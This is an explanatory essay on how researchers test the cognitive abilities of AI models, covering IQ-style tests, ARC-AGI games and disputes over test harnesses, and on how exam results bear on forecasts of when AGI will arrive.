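The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale is the IQ test psychologists use most. It has four parts (verbal comprehension, working memory, perceptual reasoning and processing speed), each with an average score of 100. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) gave the test to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They turned each question into a prompt that followed the test manual closely, had clinical psychologists mark the answers, and compared the results with those of people in their late twenties.

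The models could take only part of the test. One perceptual task requires arranging real blocks, so the researchers replaced it with a spare task from the same scale. They left out the speed tasks because they saw no way to give them to a model under the standard conditions. A full IQ score requires those tasks, so no model received one.

The table shows six of the models, with percentiles in brackets, as Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) report them in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*.

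| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 (99) | 150 (above 99.9) | 50 (below 0.1) |
| GPT-4o | 141 (99.7) | 150 (above 99.9) | 58 (0.3) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 (82) | 139 (99.5) | 50 (below 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 (99.7) | 145 (99.9) | 50 (below 0.1) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 (99) | 150 (above 99.9) | 52 (below 0.1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 (99.9) | 145 (99.9) | 81 (10) |

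GPT-4o's three scores average 116, which suggests a fairly bright person but doesn't represent any of the three results. The perceptual tasks all use pictures. In one, the test-taker has to spot what is missing, such as a woman's shadow when the sign next to her casts one. All six models scored at the 0.1 percentile on that task.

Both the highest and lowest scores should be read with some caution. The working memory tasks are easy for a program that can look back at its input, and the researchers acknowledge that converting the tasks to text sometimes gave the models an advantage. The low scores may exaggerate the models' weaknesses. A person who scored 50 on perceptual reasoning would probably struggle with much of daily life, but a model that reasons well enough might get the same score because it misread the picture.

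### The AIQ tests

The Wechsler tasks could not track the models' progress because they were too easy in some areas and too hard in others. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues therefore wrote a second set of tests, the Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), with 428 questions in nine groups. Its longest digit strings are 1,600 digits long, compared with nine on the Wechsler test.

Two of the groups test the same algebra, one with written descriptions of balance scales and the other with pictures of them. A question might have three yellow triangles balancing three purple crosses and ask what would balance one yellow triangle. If a model does better with the descriptions, its difficulty is in reading the pictures.

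The table shows results for four of the six Gemini models tested, from oldest to newest.

| Task | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro | 3.0 Flash | 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 96.7% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| Repeating and reordering strings (four tests) | 56–78% | 89–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Algebra in words | 61.5% | 89.7% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Algebra in pictures | 28.2% | 69.2% | 92.3% | 97.4% |
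| Completing a pattern of shapes | 35.6% | 62.2% | 84.4% | 80.0% |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 55.1% | 63.3% | 69.4% | 79.6% |

OpenAI's models, from o1 to GPT-5.4, also improved unevenly on the picture tests.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues describe progress in organising visual information as "largely stagnant" and suggest that larger models and more training may not be enough to fix it, but their own figures support a milder conclusion. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a 33-point gap between algebra in words and algebra in pictures, which had disappeared by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scores for finding the missing part rose slowly at first, from 27 out of 49 to 31, and then to 39 (80%). The margins of error are wide on tests this short, and the AIQ compares models with one another, not with people, so it can't show whether 80% is a poor result by human standards.

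*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) compared language models with people on three tests adapted from ones psychologists use: completing a pattern, searching boxes for hidden tokens without opening the same box twice, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. The best models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, matched or beat people when the tests were in text, but did worse when they used images. People found the patterns harder in text, and the format made no significant difference to their results on the box search.

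In one version of the box search, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 out of 1 when the researchers added a written description to the picture, though the description contained no new information. The models also received a list of their past moves, so they didn't have to remember anything, and remembering is the hard part for people. Results from images also varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. The human sample was only 9 to 11 people, but the pattern matches the Wechsler and AIQ results.

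### GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as a full score on ten mental abilities, worth ten points each. The table shows the scores that make up GPT-4's total of 27 and GPT-5's total of 57.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
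| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Exams and IQ puzzles mostly test the first four abilities. GPT-5 got 36 of the 40 points for those, and 21 of the 60 points for the others.

The zero score is for learning something and remembering it later. In the test, a model might have to summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user shared yesterday, or format a balance sheet by a standard they discussed earlier in the week. Developers can work around the problem by putting the old material back into the model's input or letting it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long inputs are expensive and stop working when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

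Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to reward breadth, and accept that other weights would also be reasonable. One odd effect is that the speed tests, which include drawing circles with a mouse, count as much as all of mathematics. Adding the scores also lets a system make up for a complete failure in one ability. A system could reach 90% while unable to store any memories, which the paper itself calls a form of amnesia. Multiplying the ten scores would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero. The researchers recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total, which avoids most of these problems.

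GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its 57% is a poor guide to current models. The model lost a point for adapting to unstated rules, which the paper tests with card sorting. Haznitrama and colleagues used the same kind of test, and the best models in their study did about as well as people when the cards were described in text. GPT-5 also got no points for visual reasoning, but the AIQ results suggest that later models would earn some. Current systems should get some of the points for storing memories if the grader counts saved notes as memory, but Hendrycks and colleagues treat looking things up as a substitute for memory.

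### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) takes the opposite approach to Humanity's Last Exam and tests models on tasks so easy that a failure would surprise people. The Google researchers started with social media posts that showed leading models making basic mistakes, then wrote new prompts of the same kinds. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related ones. One prompt shows a photograph and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

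Most tests report how often a model is right on a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues add two measures. Pass@4 counts a success if the model is right at least once in four attempts, and pass^4 only if it is right every time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@4 = 1 − (1 − p)^4

pass^4 = p^4

A model that is right 90% of the time has a pass@4 of 99.99% and a pass^4 of about 66%. It can clearly do the task, but a company that needs four correct answers in a row would fail to get them about a third of the time.

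Kelly and colleagues also apply the two measures to whole families, so a model has to handle small changes to a task as well as repeated attempts. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. They solved every family at least once, but averaged only 85.8% when every attempt had to succeed, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models tested, the gap between the two family measures ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

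Arithmetic alone could explain the drop for the top models. Someone who answers 97% of questions correctly will get four in a row right only 89% of the time, so the lower figure is not evidence of a separate weakness.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than on text and symbols. This is a much milder form of the weakness that appeared on the Wechsler test in 2024.

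The researchers chose the prompts in a way that makes the models look worse than they would on easy tasks in general. They kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and they required that a failure would look absurd. A score of 86% therefore does not mean that models fail at 14% of easy tasks. The five models included a small, cheap one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so leading models may never have failed on some of the prompts.

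The test does show that models that can solve research problems still fail at some easy tasks. They can miscount mugs, for example, which someone who had seen only their mathematics results would not expect.

### ARC-AGI, from puzzles to games

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Measuring it requires a test that controls for what test-takers already know and how much practice they have had. The ARC-AGI puzzles therefore rely on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and that shapes have an inside and an outside. Each puzzle has its own rule, which test-takers have to learn on the spot from only a few examples.

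In ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet released in 2019, each example is a pair of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the test-taker has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how slowly programs improved. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. ARC Prize (2024) reports that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest. Much of the gain came from test-time training, in which a program adjusts the model's internal numbers using the examples in the puzzle it is trying to solve.

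Larger language models did not do much better on these puzzles until developers trained them to reason at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3. According to ARC Prize's paper, models without this kind of reasoning still did badly on the first version of the puzzles in March 2026. This is some evidence that the puzzles tested more than stored knowledge.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes. The winning contest entry that year scored 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 results and the best scored 91.25%.

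By then ARC Prize had begun to doubt that the first two versions still measured learning. A developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not. As evidence, it cites the reasoning that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think produced during a test. The puzzles represent colours as numbers, and the model correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC-AGI. A model that has practised on similar puzzles needs to learn much less during the test.

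ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to work them out by experimenting, then use that knowledge on harder levels. The games contain no words or familiar symbols. ARC Prize keeps 110 of the games private, and these use different mechanics from the public ones, so practice on the public games should help less.

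Completing a level isn't enough for a high score. If a typical person needs h actions and the model needs a, the model's score for the level is:

score = (h/a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A model that takes fewer actions than a person gets extra credit, up to a cap. Later levels count for more.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the best of four leading models. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the human score at 100%. The table shows how the best scores on each version have changed, and its newest figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

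| Version | An early score | Best score by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | about 20% (2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 24% (2025 contest) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5% (at release) | 100% |

A model could do well on one version of the test and badly on the next. In November 2026, the model Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the second version and 2.55% on the third.

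### The dispute over harnesses

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the private games, although it had recently solved an open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. After every action, ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once that list grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest entries.

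OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning, and instead of deleting old entries, it used compaction, which summarises the earlier part of a long record. The model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize had good reason to use a bare harness, because a developer who knows the games can build part of the solution into the software. The score then reflects the developer's intelligence as well as the model's. In an early test, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. One of them raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

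Outside researchers used a more elaborate harness to score about 99% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games without changing the models. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. ARC Prize does not accept public-game scores as evidence of progress towards AGI, because developers can study those games in advance.

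When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on 55 private games with two harnesses. The standard harness let the model write notes and carry them forward. The provider adapter kept the model's private reasoning and used compaction, as OpenAI had recommended. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
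|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large rise in two months.

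ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. The provider adapter seems the better test of whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game, because it contains no strategies for the games and lets the model remember its recent thinking, as a human player does. The standard harness is useful for comparing models from different companies under equal conditions, and for testing how well a model chooses what to write down. Zeng and colleagues' harness differs from both because they designed it around this kind of game.

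Other companies caught up within weeks. According to Faisal, by November Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 99.1%, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 97.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2, with the provider adapter, had scored 100%.

### Comparison with human players

People often fail to finish the games, even though the human score is 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public in San Francisco, who played each game once without instructions. ARC Prize accepted a game if at least two of about ten testers completed it. All ten people who tried one of the public games finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. Across the 25 public games, people finished in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on these games by the official formula.

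By that standard, GPT-6 Astra probably outscored the average person even with the standard harness, since its 62.7% was on private games that are harder for people too. With the provider adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so it excludes everyone who got stuck. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded, but reports that this was wrong for the leading models. Once they figure out how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as a person.

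GPT-6 Astra's notes help explain how. It recorded positions, rules and plans in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms.

However, the action count excludes thinking, and a model can reason at great length between moves. The run used for the human comparison cost $17,332, or about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each one they finished.

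The count also leaves out experience gained before the game began, which Chollet's definition takes into account. Outsiders don't know how many similar games OpenAI used in training. People also bring years of experience to the games, in many cases including video games. Simple memorisation is an unlikely explanation because the games are private, but practice on thousands of generated games could still have helped. GPT-6 Astra's result is strong evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar rules quickly within a single session, but weaker evidence that it would learn as quickly in a field that looks nothing like a grid game.

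### Why ARC Prize does not call this AGI

When ARC Prize released data on how people performed on its test, it wrote that AGI did not yet exist and cited the data as evidence. GPT-6 Astra then beat the human baseline on the same test, but ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW.

ARC Prize had already stated at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so this is not a case of moving the goalposts, though it could look like one. Its reasons were that the games have a narrow format, respond to the same action in the same way every time, and each have a fixed goal that the player can reach. Most of what people learn to do, such as managing a team or running a farm, has none of these features. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, and 135 games are a small sample from a narrow part of that range.

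ARC Prize has no test that would settle the question, which weakens its position. Each version of its test measures a gap its designers can see at the time, and they design a new version when models close that gap. ARC Prize is now considering how to test AI for open-ended innovation and self-improvement. A long series of closed gaps should raise our confidence that models are becoming more general, even if no single test is decisive.

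*ARC-AGI-3* also proposes an explanation for the uneven profile. It suggests that reasoning models do well where they have enough knowledge of the field and developers can check answers automatically during training, as in mathematics and programming. The paper, from March and April 2026, concludes that models have limited ability to handle new fields. That conclusion is less convincing now that models have mastered the games. But games also provide a clear signal of success, so their mastery is consistent with the explanation. If the explanation is right, models should improve more slowly where success is hard to define or check.

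### Lasting learning and physical tasks

Some of the claimed gaps have closed. Leading models can now find the rule in a new abstract puzzle and learn a simple game without instructions, two things critics had good reason to think they could not do. They perceive images much better than before, but errors in perception still cause most of their failures on easy questions. They are also less consistent on such questions than someone relying on them would want.

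Learning that lasts is a larger gap. GPT-6 Astra learned each game during the test, but its internal numbers stayed the same, so a fresh copy would have to learn the same game again unless someone supplied the first copy's notes. The contest agents in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) work similarly. Each agent tests ideas about a game's rules in short bursts of actions and saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files, which remain available when the model's input fills up and the agent has to start a new one. Frieder's best entry scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with a much smaller model than GPT-6 Astra and no training on the test games.

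Whether using files of this kind counts as learning depends partly on the definition. People also rely on notebooks, and a company may not care whether an agent remembers a client's preferences or looks them up. Notes work well for anything that someone can put into words, such as the rules of a game, but less well for skills that depend on practice. A trainee radiologist learns to see a faint shadow on a scan by looking at thousands of scans, and written advice replaces only a little of that. Developers can give a model the same practice by training it further, but they control that process and run it separately from the model's work, while a person learns on the job. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a solution might be to add a module that keeps adjusting the model's internal numbers as it gains experience.

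None of these tests measures physical ability. The Wechsler researchers dropped the task with real blocks, Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out movement and touch, and ARC Prize made its games turn-based so that reflexes wouldn't matter. These choices are sensible for measuring mental ability, but physical ability matters under OpenAI's work-based definition of AGI. A perfect score on a grid game is no evidence that a system could control a robot well enough to do manual work.

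## From present ability to a date

Today's models still lack some abilities that most definitions of AGI require, such as retaining what they learn from one task to the next. An exam score can't show how soon developers will add these abilities, because it describes one model at one moment. A forecast needs measurements from different times to establish a trend, and a reason to expect the trend to continue.

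Exams are poorly suited to measuring trends because they have a maximum mark. GPT-3.5 scored 590 on SAT mathematics and GPT-4 scored 700. Another rise of the same size would have reached 810, but the maximum is 800. Once models reach the maximum, their scores stay flat however fast they improve. A trend in a measure without a ceiling can at least be extrapolated to a date. METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that a model can finish half the time, was about 12 hours in February 2026. If it kept doubling every 129 days, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours around September 2028. Treating that as a date for AGI would still require an argument that a system with that time horizon is AGI.

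### The SAT criterion on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines many people's forecasts of future events. One of its best-known questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, dates from January 2020, when a user named Anthony posted it. To count, a single AI system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges chat by text and try to tell the program from a person, at the standard of the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest that no longer runs
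- do well on the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which common sense is needed to work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the full mathematics section of an SAT from about 2015 to 2020, working only from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

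The 75th percentile was a score of 600 in 2016, so GPT-4's 700 in March 2023 was high enough. In February 2026 Mollick counted three of the four criteria as met, all but the video game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He said GPT-4.5 had met the Turing test criterion, GPT-3 the pronoun criterion and GPT-4 the SAT criterion. The question requires one system to meet all four, but a current model could probably meet those three.

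The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data is a bigger obstacle. It guards against contamination, but data drawn from much of the internet almost certainly includes more than ten, and outsiders can't check the number. A strict judge might therefore never accept a model's SAT result.

*Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (Lifeboat, 2023) reports that in July 2023 the combined forecast for this question was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast made in early 2020. Since then the forecast date has slipped by almost a year for each year that has passed. The table uses later figures from Metaculus.

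| When people made the forecast | Median date | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | January 2026 | 2.5 years |
| Late 2024 | 11 December 2026 | about 2 years |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 2 years |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 2 years |

A date can recede like this without anyone making a mistake if the event has the same chance of happening every month, because its median date then always stays the same distance away. A median of two years corresponds to a chance of just under 3% a month. But models improved enormously between 2023 and 2026, which should have shortened the wait. The forecast probably now depends on the question's rules, such as whether anyone will run the video game test properly and whether a judge will overlook the limit on SAT exams.

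Forecasters did better on a question about a test score alone. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of 30 August for when a model would exceed an IQ of 130 on a test outside its training data, though only 12 had answered. GPT-5.6 scored 136 on Tracking AI's unpublished puzzles in July.

Metaculus also has a stricter question about "general AI". According to Longterm Wiki, the system must average 90% on the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject. It must also solve programming problems, pass a very hard Turing test and assemble a model Ferrari from a kit. In October 2025 the median forecast was June 2033, and in June 2026 it was February 2033. Leading models do very well on academic questions, so the stricter question's later date presumably has more to do with assembling the Ferrari than with the exam questions.

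### From "smart high schooler" to AGI by 2027

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently worked at OpenAI, published the best-known extrapolation that starts from exam results. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of his series *Situational Awareness*, he compares GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high schooler. He bases the last comparison partly on GPT-4 outscoring most high school students on the SAT and AP exams.

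He then asks what produced the improvement and how much more to expect. He attributes it partly to computing power and algorithmic efficiency, meaning better methods that get the same performance from less computing. He multiplies the two to get "effective compute".

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3,000 to 10,000 times | 100 times very likely, 1,000 times plausible |
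| Algorithmic efficiency | 10 to 100 times | 10 to 1,000 times, best guess 100 |
| Effective compute | about 30,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 1 million times, best guess 100,000 |

Aschenbrenner also expects gains from "unhobbling", which means removing limits that keep a model from using the ability it has. In 2024, for example, models could not operate a computer, could not work on a problem for long and had no lasting memory. He concludes that another jump as large as the one from preschooler to high schooler is likely by the end of 2027. It would produce systems that can do the work of an AI researcher and basically any remote job, which is what he means by AGI.

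His figures are slightly more optimistic than the trends he cites. He estimates that computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, which together make a factor of ten a year, or 10,000 over four years. His best guess of 100,000 requires computing power to grow at the upper end of his range.

Exams only supply labels such as "high-schooler" for the models' ability in this argument, but the conclusion depends on those labels. Even if effective compute rises by the same factor again, ability may not rise by another step as large as the one from preschooler to high-schooler, because nobody has a scale on which such steps are equal. Similarly, if a boy's growth between the ages of four and seventeen were projected over the next thirteen years, he would be expected to reach nearly two and a half metres. Aschenbrenner had reason to expect models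 to keep improving, since companies were planning far larger data centres and each increase in effective compute had made models better. But that evidence comes from investment and research, and doesn't depend on GPT-4's exam results.

In *AGI by 2027?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to calling GPT-4 a smart high schooler. He wrote that it did some things better than a smart high schooler and some worse, but few reliably. He would not hire it, even with a robot body, for most jobs that teenagers do, such as lifeguarding or working in a restaurant.

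Aschenbrenner admits that his margins of error are large. He gives particular attention to the "data wall", the risk that developers will run out of useful text to train on. He expected developers to get past it by having models practise on problems and learn from their failures, a method similar to the training on checkable problems that later became standard.

Several of his shorter-term predictions have come true. He expected the next generation or two of models to master GPQA, a graduate-level science test. The best model scored about 60% at the time, and leading models now score above 92%. Models also reason at length, operate computers and work for hours on one task. With a year left before his deadline, models still lack lasting memory, and in July 2026 even the best agent failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

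### How much a pass should change a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. Let N be the claim that AGI is near and E the event that a model passes some exam:

P(N | E) = P(E | N)·P(N) / [P(E | N)·P(N) + P(E | not N)·P(not N)]

Suppose that before the exam someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near. They are 95% sure that a model would pass if AGI were near, but think there is only a 10% chance of a pass if it were not. After a pass, the probability is:

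(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.27 ≈ 70%

Now change one number. If the chance of a pass is 80% even when AGI is not near, the result is:

(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.83 ≈ 23%

People who draw different conclusions from the same exam result disagree about how likely a model would be to pass if AGI were not near. In 2020, an illustrative estimate of 10% might have seemed reasonable for the SAT or the bar exam, because only people had been seen to pass them. By 2026, many models of very different ability had passed, including some, such as GPT-4o, that did badly at practical work. Once every new model passes an exam, we would expect a pass whether AGI is two years away or thirty, so a pass is almost no evidence about timing.

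A failure would be more informative. With the second set of numbers, it would lower the probability that AGI is near from 20% to about 6%.

Adding more exams doesn't help much either. If a second exam were independent of the first and equally informative, two passes would raise the 70% to about 96%. But models that do well on one written test usually do well on others. A model that passes the bar exam will probably pass the SAT too, so seeing it do so would barely change the probability.

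The date of a pass can still be informative when it is surprising. Aschenbrenner cites MATH, a set of problems from high school mathematics contests. When it was released in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of the problems. That August, professional forecasters predicted the best score for June 2022. The actual score, about 50%, was far above the top of their range. Anyone who had shared their expectations had good reason to conclude that AI was progressing faster than they had thought. This supports shorter timelines in general, but not any particular date for AGI.

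### Predictions from the time of GPT-4

People who thought in 2023 and 2024 that AGI was near often meant different things by it, which affects how their predictions look now. In March 2024 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that AGI would arrive within five years if it meant passing human tests. Leading models now pass almost any written exam that people set for one another, so his prediction about tests came true early. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 claim that AGI already existed depends on their definition, so it can't turn out to be too early or too late. Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. He told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that "we got AGI when we started to have language".

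Forecasts that named a date and a demanding standard have done worse. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and it wasn't. January 2026, the date in the Metaculus forecast, also passed without a system that met all four criteria. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted without much confidence that AI would be smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, a period that doesn't begin until 2028.

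Sceptics have a mixed record too. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in February 2023 that language models were an off-ramp on the highway to human-level AI. It counts against him that systems built on language models have since proved new theorems and learned unfamiliar games. His defenders can reply that developers had to add extensive training beyond predicting text, and that the models still lack the lasting memory he considered essential. Narayanan and Kapoor were right in 2023 that exam results were a poor guide to professional work, but they underestimated how quickly models would become useful to professionals.

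Two reviews of AI forecasts seem to contradict each other. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had resolved five prominent predictions by September 2026, of which one was correct and four were too optimistic. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had been too pessimistic. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and Todd reports that his own forecasts from March 2025 did too.

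The Ledger and Todd mostly assessed predictions by different people. The Ledger selects the loudest predictions, which tend to come from company leaders and other enthusiasts, and Todd found that company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic. He suggests that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

The Ledger's one correct prediction was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two of its misses were about jobs. Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions are too few to establish a pattern, but these results fit what happened with the MATH and IQ forecasts. Models have tended to reach predicted test scores on time or early, while large changes to work have taken longer than enthusiasts expected.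 A date for AGI in the workplace inferred from exam results will therefore probably be too early.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said that people might look back on Astra as the arrival of AGI, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When someone asked if this was an official declaration, Brockman replied that AGI no longer had any effect under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

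Days later, Huang declared that "AGI has arrived". Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra*, connects the statement with the more than 100,000 Nvidia processors OpenAI used to train the model, with 400,000 more to come. Huang had already made such a declaration earlier that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. As TechSpot points out in its headline, Nvidia profits when people believe him. That is a reason to examine his evidence carefully, though it doesn't make him wrong.

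OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023 with its score on the bar exam, but it made little use of exams written for people in its case for Astra. The Astra announcement opened with scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC Prize's games and 100% on ExploitBench (a cybersecurity test). In demonstrations, Astra formatted a legal contract, built a 3D game and booked a tennis court. OpenAI also said Astra had laid out a circuit board, drafted a tax return and helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers.

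In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, notes that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. It lists earlier proposals that would require very different evidence. These include the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the employment test, in which a machine has to do the jobs people do for pay.

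The AGI Society also separates what Astra did from what OpenAI's systems did together. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. If general intelligence has to belong to one system, the proof's discovery isn't evidence that Astra has it.

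ARC Prize, whose test supplied some of the strongest evidence, called Astra a step change in what leading models can do but did not accept that it was AGI, because the test's games are so narrow. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints from independent researchers that Astra's record scores depended on heavily optimised prompts. This objection is weaker for the game results, because ARC Prize ran that test itself, on games it keeps private.

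Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but doubted how robust its abilities were. He expected it to do best where a computer can check the answers and to have many problems with open-ended tasks. He asked whether it could do any of the ten tasks in a bet he made in 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing legal briefs without invented cases, mastering almost any new video game within hours, making Nobel-calibre discoveries and converting any published mathematical proof into a computer-checkable form. Marcus wrote in September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that models are now close to achieving the proof-conversion task, if they haven't done so already.

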